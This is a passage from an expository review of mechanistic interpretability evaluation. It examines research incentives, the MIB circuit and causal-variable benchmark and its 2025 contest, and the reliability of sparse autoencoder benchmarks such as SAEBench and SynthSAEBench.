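According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in online chat groups, or at invite-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they thought it could speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Forums can help with comparison because anyone can quickly post a failed replication without persuading reviewers that it is novel, but researchers who don't read the forum won't see it.

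Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that long worked separately. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016. Members of the newer community mostly came from AI safety, often had no background in NLP, and sometimes reinvented existing tools. For example, a widely read guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, though two other groups had used it in 2020. One NLP researcher complained that a paper from the newer community had ignored about five years of related work, including better methods it should have compared itself with.

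Because of this separation, SAE researchers missed some useful checks. NLP researchers had already learned that a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with control experiments and simpler probes, which SAE researchers could have borrowed because they faced much the same problem.

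Companies influenced what other researchers worked on. Anthropic publishes much of its research in its own online series, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to its 2023 results on SAEs, all from 2024. When many groups work on one method, they have more reason to compare versions of it, but perhaps less reason to ask whether a different method would do better. Company reports are also hard to check. Shi and colleagues note that several important measurements come from self-published reports on private models, so outsiders can read the methods but can't rerun the experiments.

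Many newcomers enter the field through short mentored projects, especially at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that began in 2021. A few months is enough to modify an SAE or study one circuit, and may be enough to compare several existing methods if somebody else has trained the models and written the code. Workshops let people present early results quickly, though a short paper has little room for a broad comparison. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these projects produced new methods and how many tested old ones.

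Openly released weights have probably helped comparison more than anything else in this list. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and training them took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, far more than most university groups have access to. Gao and colleagues released their code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, but outsiders can't examine GPT-4. These collections let different groups test the same latents. They are less useful for comparing designs, since Gemma Scope uses only JumpReLU. Barez and colleagues add that most evidence on SAE variants comes from the Gemma and Llama families, so it may not hold for other models.

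### Novelty, citations and the missing pressure

Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field rewards the wrong work, because papers can be accepted for methodological novelty alone while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". Other machine learning researchers have to show gains on established benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues call this pressure a "forcing function" and say interpretability lacks it. They also criticise the habit of comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and not with ordinary alternatives such as changing the prompt.

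This is a position paper, and its account of reviewing is argued rather than measured. Its main figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Reviewers there were presumably looking for this problem, and the paper gives no figure for other workshops. The figure also supports the complaint about practical use better than the one about missing comparisons, because a paper can compare circuit methods carefully and still give developers nothing to act on.

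Benchmark pressure is also less reliable than Orgad and colleagues suggest, since pruning researchers had objective scores and still often skipped comparisons.

Citations offer some more direct evidence. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers from two leading NLP conferences and the work connected to them. Papers cited influential interpretability and analysis work most often as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other subjects were most often cited for their methods.

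One would expect this pattern if researchers seldom compared interpretability methods, but it has other explanations. Many of the papers report a finding about a model and contain no method to compare. The study also leaves out forum posts and the main machine learning conferences, where much of the mechanistic work appeared.

Orgad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the field's influence is mostly conceptual. Mosbach and colleagues were more positive. They examined 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on its ten most cited papers, and found that over 33% proposed new methods. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP. When they asked what was missing from interpretability research, 10% of the answers mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods, which makes such work hard to evaluate.

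### What differed from attribution research

SAE researchers, like the developers of class activation maps, often changed one step of an existing method and reported a better score on a proxy metric. Their main metric was also close to their training objective, since SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, just as nobody knew the correct saliency map for a photograph.

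Researchers who study circuits and latents could intervene inside the model from the start. Activation patching uses activations that the model produced on another prompt, so unnatural inputs are less of a problem than with pixel deletion. But the patched activation and the rest of the network may still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

Interventions also make it easier to prove a claim wrong. The claim that a head carries the name Mary predicts what will happen when someone replaces the head's activation, whereas a heatmap by itself predicts very little. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, agree that mechanistic claims tend to be more falsifiable, but find that many do badly when tested. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control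 the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one case they cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text.

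## What have benchmarks of circuits and causal variables shown?

For years, most groups that studied circuits scored their methods on their own tasks and in their own way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with two tracks. One compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding causal variables, which are quantities, such as the country a city is in, that the network represents according to a proposed explanation.

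### How to score a circuit

A tester runs the model on a prompt, leaves the circuit alone, and replaces the signals from everything outside it with signals from an altered prompt that has a different answer. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer over the altered prompt's answer, measured as the difference between the raw scores (logits) it gives them. The circuit's faithfulness is

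f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is the preference of the full network, m(∅) is the preference when the tester replaces everything, and m(C) is the preference when only the circuit C is intact. The score f is 1 when the circuit matches the full network and 0 when it is no better than an empty circuit.

This formula scores one circuit, but most methods rank all the connections in a network, and the top-ranked connections can form a circuit of any size. MIB therefore measures f at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections, and takes the area under the curve of f against circuit size.

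Suppose m(N) = 3 and m(∅) = −2. The second value is negative because the model now prefers the altered prompt's answer. The table gives scores for two imaginary methods at four evenly spaced sizes, so the area is the average.

| Share of network kept | Method A: m(C) | Method A: f | Method B: m(C) | Method B: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.6 |
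| 100% | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |

Method B reaches 1.6 because some parts of a network reduce its tendency to give the right answer. A circuit that leaves those parts out can have a stronger tendency to give it than the full network does.

MIB's first score, CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio), is the area under the curve, and higher is better. Method A gets 0.95 and method B gets 1.15, so B ranks first. The second score, CMD (integrated circuit-model distance), is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Method A gets 0.05 and method B gets 0.45, so A ranks first.

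Mueller and colleagues kept both scores because researchers mean two different things by a circuit. Some mean the part of the network that does the task well, and CPR suits that meaning. Others mean the smallest part that behaves like the whole network, including its mistakes, and they need CMD.

### MIB's circuit results

Two of MIB's four tasks are well studied: completing the sentence about Mary and John, and adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because few circuit researchers had studied them. One is a set of multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and the other is ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. MIB uses a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

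Each of the four tasks also has a hidden test set. Researchers upload their circuits, and the benchmark's server scores them on it. For the Mary and John task, the hidden set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The hidden sets protect MIB from the kind of tuning on test data that inflated results in metric learning.

Attribution patching and other gradient-based methods did best at finding circuits, along with mask-optimisation methods, which use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. Circuits made of individual connections also scored better than circuits made of whole components. The table shows some hidden-test results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). EAP is attribution patching applied to connections, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. The last three columns show CMD, for which lower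 is better.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen | Harder science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, altered prompt | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG on activations, altered prompt | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

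All the gradient methods are far better than chance. On CPR, EAP-IG on inputs beat plain EAP in all 11 combinations of task and model that Arad and colleagues list. On CMD, it did better in four, tied in four and did worse in three. Integrated gradients therefore help mostly in finding circuits that do the task well, and their advantage in finding circuits that behave like the model is much less certain.

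The "known circuit" column comes from a fifth model, built with InterpBench. Nobody knows which connections GPT-2 really uses, so Gupta and colleagues trained small networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assign each step of a simple program to a part of the network. Training then rewards the network when swapping an assigned part's activation changes the output as the program specifies, and penalises it when any other part affects the output. The score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5.

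On this model, EAP with average activations beat EAP-IG on inputs, although its CMD was much worse on GPT-2 and Qwen. A method that produces more faithful circuits can evidently be worse at finding the true ones. One small artificial network is limited evidence, but it is the only model in MIB whose connections can be checked directly. None of the methods submitted to the 2025 contest has a score on it.

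### Finding a causal variable

For the second track, researchers state what a part of the model represents and then test the claim by swapping features between inputs. For example, they might claim that a model adding two numbers first works out whether to carry a 1. It doesn't need to for 23 + 14, which is 37, but it does for 27 + 15. If they copy the features that represent the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 47 instead of 37. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

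One of MIB's tests comes from RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, a researcher copies the "country" features of Tokyo into the model's representation of Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Swapping the whole representation fails this test because the continent changes too.

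The methods differ in how they divide up the vector before the swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses examples of swaps and their correct results to learn a rotation, so that a few of the rotated dimensions hold the variable. The masking methods start with a fixed set of features and learn which ones to swap. These features can be the vector's raw dimensions, its principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives percentages averaged over layers.

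| Features swapped | Continent, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Position of right option, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 31 | 54 | 77 |
| Raw dimensions | 66 | 33 | 47 | 66 |
| Principal components | 63 | 32 | 37 | 53 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 32 | 38 | 58 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 29 | 35 | 46 |

DAS usually did best, as expected for a method that learns its features from the variable it has to find. The SAE result is harder to explain, because a mask over SAE latents did no better than a mask over raw dimensions with the same supervision. Mueller and colleagues found one exception, the continent variable in Gemma, where the SAE scored 72% at its best layer and the raw dimensions 71%. They also found that SAE performance ranged from close to the best method to close to the worst.

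A sound method can still score low if the model doesn't compute the variable in any one place. This may be why no method did much better than swapping the whole vector on the carry variable in Gemma's addition. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics and no general algorithm. If so, there may be little for a method to find.

High scores can also mislead. When the variable is the answer in the multiple-choice task, swapping the whole vector at the best layer works 100% of the time in both Gemma and Llama. At that layer the vector presumably holds the answer and little else that matters, so the swap doesn't test whether a method can separate one variable from others.

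### The 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing language models, ran a contest on MIB in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight circuit methods between them, and a fourth team entered two methods for causal variables.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined existing methods in two ways. In parallel, it averaged the scores that EAP and two versions of EAP-IG gave each connection. In sequence, it used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower mask-optimisation method. Averaging all four sets of scores worked best. With GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, this average reached a CPR of 2.43. The best of MIB's own methods in the same table reached 2.30, using a method that patches connections one at a time and takes a lot of compute. With Qwen on the same task, the average reached 1.88 and the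 best MIB result was 1.63. With Qwen on multiple-choice questions, the figures were 1.19 and 1.16. The four-way average was reported only for these three combinations of model and task.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they used them to choose connections. A connection can help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped any connection whose score had an unstable sign. Their method had a higher CPR than EAP-IG on inputs in seven of the nine combinations it covered. Its CMD was better in three, tied in three and worse in three, including a much worse result for Llama on multiple choice (0.45 against 0.14). Arad and colleagues describe the gains across the contest as notable. That seems fair for CPR, though several of the gains are small.

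The two entries for causal variables added non-linear steps to DAS. On RAVEL with Llama, they raised its average from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. Arad and colleagues warn that part of this gain may be an illusion. Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough non-linear map can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain, because the map can compute the variable itself. The simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody ran the controls that would settle whether the gain is real.

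Four teams is few for a benchmark with 23 authors, and even fewer were independent. The team that entered the causal variable track shared eight of its nine members with Mondorf's team. Nikankin's team included several MIB authors, two of whom also organised the contest. Few outsiders therefore took part, though the overlap doesn't make the scores suspect, because the test data were hidden. Many entries also covered only some of the models, which Arad and colleagues suggest may be due to limited memory or computing time.

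### The leaderboard in 2026

People probably use MIB more than the contest suggests. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes prompts and both scores from MIB. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses MIB's Llama circuits to test a new rule for passing gradients backward. Like the contest entries, each paper uses the benchmark to support its own method.

By September 2026, the method MAttr led the official leaderboard for circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns one score per component. At each training step, it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from the altered prompt. It then adjusts the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the right answer. Because k keeps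 changing, a single training run gives good circuits of every size.

A CPR of 5.6 is suspicious because circuits that copied the full model exactly would score 1. The winning circuits must favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and point out another, which is that CPR gives as much weight to circuits containing 50% to 100% of the network as to all the smaller ones together. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that half.

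They therefore added a measure called compactness, which tracks how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. MAttr scored highest on this measure for some kinds of component and slightly below integrated gradients for others.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) rescored MAttr's published circuits on MIB's public test data and found that most of MAttr's lead on CPR came from overshooting the full model. They summed 1 − CMD over 12 combinations of task and model, so a perfect score is 12. MAttr scored 1.0 and their own method, JuntaLearner, scored 9.1. MAttr's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, which is worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that random circuits scored in the contest.

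The comparison somewhat disadvantages MAttr, which was trained to strengthen the right answer, not to imitate the model. Methods in the contest could also do well on both scores by using different circuits for each. Mondorf and colleagues' combined method has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 on the same task. No single set of circuits can have both scores, because CMD, the area between the curve and 1, is at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, which here is 1.43. *Circuit Fingerprints* seems to score one set of circuits both ways, and it reports a CPR of 0.97 for EAP-IG with GPT-2 on that task, compared with 1.85 in the contest. Readers therefore can't safely compare numbers from two papers, even when both use the same benchmark.

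Integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017, appears throughout these results. EAP-IG applies it to connections, and Mondorf's and Nikankin's teams both built on EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues prove that MAttr's expected scores equal a version of integrated gradients after one step of plain gradient descent, and that further training moves the scores away from it. They add that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover MAttr, because MAttr optimises a stated task and doesn't have to satisfy completeness.

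The workshop's 2026 call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2026) lists no MIB contest. Instead, the organisers invited papers that rerun published interpretability results with stronger controls, such as random baselines, and called such work "typically challenging to publish". The workshop's Reproducibility Challenge also welcomed negative results. Several of MIB's authors were among the organisers.

### Scores depend on how components are removed

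Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness can depend heavily on details of how the tester removes the rest of the network. The loan formula, g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃, reproduces the problem. Suppose an applicant has both proofs of income and the old bank account, and half of all applicants have each document, so every average is 0.5. One "circuit" keeps only the first proof, and another keeps only the account. The tester can replace the missing values with those from an empty file or with the averages.

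| Circuit | f, empty file | f, average values |
|---|---|---|
| First proof of income | 0.77 | 0 |
| Old bank account | 0.23 | 1 |

With average values, x₁ + x₂ already reaches the cap of 1, so restoring the first proof adds nothing. The ranking reverses although neither the formula nor the circuits have changed. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit for circuits, notes that rankings of real discovery methods reverse in the same way, and that each research group's code has its own choice of values built in.

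MIB supplies an altered prompt for every test prompt, so every entrant is tested with the same replacement. This makes scores comparable within the benchmark, but it can't show that the replacement is the right one. It may also have biased the finding by Mueller and colleagues that methods using altered prompts beat methods using averages. The faithfulness test also uses altered prompts, so those methods estimate the quantity it measures. On the known circuit, EAP did better with averages than with altered prompts.

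Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the worse of two circuits scores higher on faithfulness, defined here as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. They swapped some components of published circuits and InterpBench circuits for others, then compared pairs of equal size. The better circuit in each pair was the one that more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a later year, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when signals outside the circuit were replaced with signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. With zeros, the higher-scoring circuit gave the full model's answer about 26 percentage points less often on average.

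For circuits that four real discovery methods produced, ranking by faithfulness favored the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. Some of these errors are probably harmless, because two circuits can have nearly the same accuracy. Geng and colleagues' test of which circuit is better also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it isn't ground truth either. They plausibly attribute the errors to the unfamiliar inputs that a circuit's components receive once everything around them has changed, which disrupt some circuits more than others. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of the 100 errors they had chosen to examine disappeared.

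MIB's choice of altered prompts looks sensible, since using signals from other prompts caused far fewer errors than using zeros on most of the tasks. Judging by the figures for real discovery methods, though, small leaderboard differences probably don't mean much.

### Narrow tasks and thin explanations

MIB's tasks use short prompts, mostly with one-word or one-letter answers, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. The multiple-choice task has only 50 hidden test questions. Mueller and colleagues say they chose the tasks to cover different kinds of reasoning, difficulty and answer format. The science questions come from a test that people already used to evaluate language models. Broader tasks are hard to add because each prompt needs a matching altered prompt. According to *CircuitKIT*, circuit discovery has mostly stayed on the same few tasks because these pairs take so much work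 to construct.

Another weakness is that faithfulness only shows that a circuit is sufficient. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over on the Mary and John task when the main ones are disabled, so a circuit can reproduce the behaviour even if the model doesn't need it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the main heads lowered the preference for the right name by only 0.14, while replacing the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they stopped later heads from compensating, the drops became 1.16 and 0.60.

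Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed two further scores. The first measures how much of the behaviour disappears when a tester removes the circuit. The second subtracts the average damage to other tasks, because removing a circuit full of general-purpose components would damage those too. Across 15 combinations of task and model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.48 on the second score and MAttr 0.36. This gap should be treated with some caution, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed both the score and JuntaLearner. Their most useful result may be that patching one attention head at a time, the field's basic technique, scored 0.47. On the largest model, though, it took 97 minutes, against about 15 for JuntaLearner.

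Even a circuit that passed all these tests might explain little. The published circuit for the Mary and John task has 963 connections in Geng and colleagues' version, and a reader can't learn from a list of them what any connection does. MIB's second track partly addresses this problem, because entrants have to name a variable and predict how the output will change. But MIB scores the two tracks separately, and the method at the top of the circuit leaderboard returns only a ranking of components.

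## Can benchmarks tell a good sparse autoencoder from a bad one?

Benchmarks can distinguish a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a completely random one, and can separate some very different designs. But most of their scores can't reliably rank close variants, which are what researchers usually need to compare. In 2026, researchers tested the benchmarks using SAEs with random parts, artificial data with known features, and repeated runs.

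### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined the usual test of reconstruction at a given sparsity with seven others.

| Metric | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Asks a language model to describe a latent from examples, then to predict from the description which other texts activate it |
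| Sparse probing | Picks the k latents that best indicate a concept, such as French text, and trains a small classifier on them alone |
| Absorption | Checks whether a general latent, such as "starts with S", stays inactive where a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Swaps latents between two entities to change one attribute without changing the others |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to biology and checks whether the model does worse on biology questions but not on others |
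| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a classifier on biased data and checks whether removing a few latents removes the bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse |

SCR and TPP were new tests. In an SCR test, the training data might contain only male doctors and female nurses, so a classifier for "doctor" also learns to rely on gender. The tester sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tries the classifier on balanced data. Suppose it was 60% accurate before the removal and 75% after, while a classifier trained on balanced data gets 90%. The removal has closed half the gap, so the score is 0.5. TPP measures side effects. If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the classifiers for other professions by an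 average of 5, the score is the difference, 0.15.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. SAEs that reconstructed better did not reliably score better on the other metrics. Among the widest SAEs on Gemma, with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) when 40 to 200 latents were active. But it reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK. Gated SAEs did better than p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption.

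Widening SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. Reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a wider SAE tends to split one concept among many latents, and that Matryoshka's nested training avoids this.

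Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. They also note that the labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents and that sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range.

SAEBench does not combine its eight metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. This avoids the problem LATEC had with averages, but it leaves researchers with eight rankings and no way to tell which reflect the quality of an SAE.

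### Data with known features

Researchers can test this with artificial data, because they choose its features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made activations of 100 numbers each by adding up, on average, 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four SAE designs on these activations and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

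When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

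The experiment leaves little doubt that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the true features, but it is much weaker evidence about which design is best. Features overlap heavily in so few dimensions. By a rough calculation, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues found no sign of TopK's advantage on a real language model and concluded that the advantage was an artefact of their simple data.

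In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic version. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features form trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when a general one, such as "dog", is active too. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real SAEs to have too few latents as well. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

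Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the features. One pairs each latent's direction wⱼ with a different true direction dᵢ so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and then takes the average:

MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the matched pairs

The other metric, F1, measures whether a latent is active at the right times. It combines the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present with the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates. A perfect SAE scores 1 on both metrics.

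Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with a top F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed poorly. Classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the features were not too hard to detect. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, evidently because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Researchers could not have shown this on a language model, because its features are unknown.

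Rankings can still vary when the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. They used the training settings from their own experiment and a recovery measure that lets several features share a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK.

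Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume in their data that features are single straight directions, but acknowledge that real features may not be. Nobody knows how strongly real features overlap or depend on one another, and language models may have properties that no one has thought to simulate. They therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable for failures, but TopK's near-perfect result on the simple data shows that success can be weak evidence that an SAE is good.

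The SynthSAEBench paper also argues that its benchmark is realistic because it reproduces known results on language models, including Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench. Chanin later used SynthSAEBench to check SAEBench's metrics. The argument is partly circular, because each benchmark is now used as evidence for the other.

### SAEs with random parts

In a test similar to the 2018 scrambling test for saliency maps, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. They reasoned that a metric of what an SAE has learned should give a much lower score to an SAE that was prevented from learning. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

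- With a **frozen decoder**, the latents' directions keep their random starting values, but the encoder learns as usual.
- With a **frozen encoder**, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move as long as its cosine with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the best restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). Korznikov and colleagues concluded that good scores on these metrics do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

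These figures do not all come from the same restricted SAE. The probing score belongs to a frozen decoder and the causal editing score to a soft-frozen one, which is far less restricted than its name suggests. Let d₀ be a latent's starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

d = 0.8·d₀ + 0.6·u

This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with d₀, as the rule requires, and a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the closest of the SAE's 73,728 starting directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a feature far more closely than a random one.

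Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out only an exact match. Because the encoder is unrestricted, a latent can still learn to respond to a feature and write out a direction that lies partly along it.

They also tried stricter limits. An SAE whose latents had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting directions scored 0.68 on causal editing and 0.64 on probing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. The metrics are therefore not very sensitive to the exact directions. But this isn't a comparison with random directions, because a latent under this limit can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its start.

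The objection does not apply to the frozen decoder and frozen encoder, because their random parts stay fixed during training. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
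| Frozen decoder, directions shaped by the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On causal editing, the frozen SAEs scored between 0.55 and 0.64, well below the trained SAE's 0.72. The frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The claim that random SAEs match trained ones is best supported for probing with a single latent. But the frozen decoder with the highest probing score had directions sampled from a distribution fitted to real activations, so it wasn't entirely random.

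Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on another layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. Across all the restricted SAEs, including the soft-frozen ones, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each average came from only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good.

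Some of the comparisons were unlikely to detect a difference between SAEs. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing, no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Close causal editing scores are therefore weak evidence that two SAEs on Llama are equally good.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses a cleaner control, an SAE whose encoder and decoder weights are both random. Chanin set its activation threshold so that it had as many active latents as a trained Gemma Scope SAE. In another control, Chanin kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction.

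| Metric | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The trained SAE beat the fully random one on every metric. But shuffling the decoder did not change scores on probing or automated interpretability, because both use only the encoder's output. This helps explain why an SAE with a frozen decoder, whose encoder is trained as usual, can do well on probing.

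Korznikov and colleagues were right that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE is good, but "random" SAEs match trained ones less often than the paper's headline figures suggest. The fully random SAE scored 0.744 on probing, which someone who knew only that guessing gives 0.5 might mistake for a sign of learning. A random SAE can beat guessing because it still receives activations from a trained language model, and with thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

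Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three restricted versions, evaluate all of them several times on the same metrics, and report the gap on each metric. This is good advice, and adding a fully random SAE would make the gaps easier to interpret.

### Chanin's audit

Chanin's main experiments ran the metrics repeatedly on the same SAE, compared them with known features, and tracked them during training. The audit covered sparse probing, a newer version of it, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the audit was not independent, although its results are unfavorable to SAEBench.

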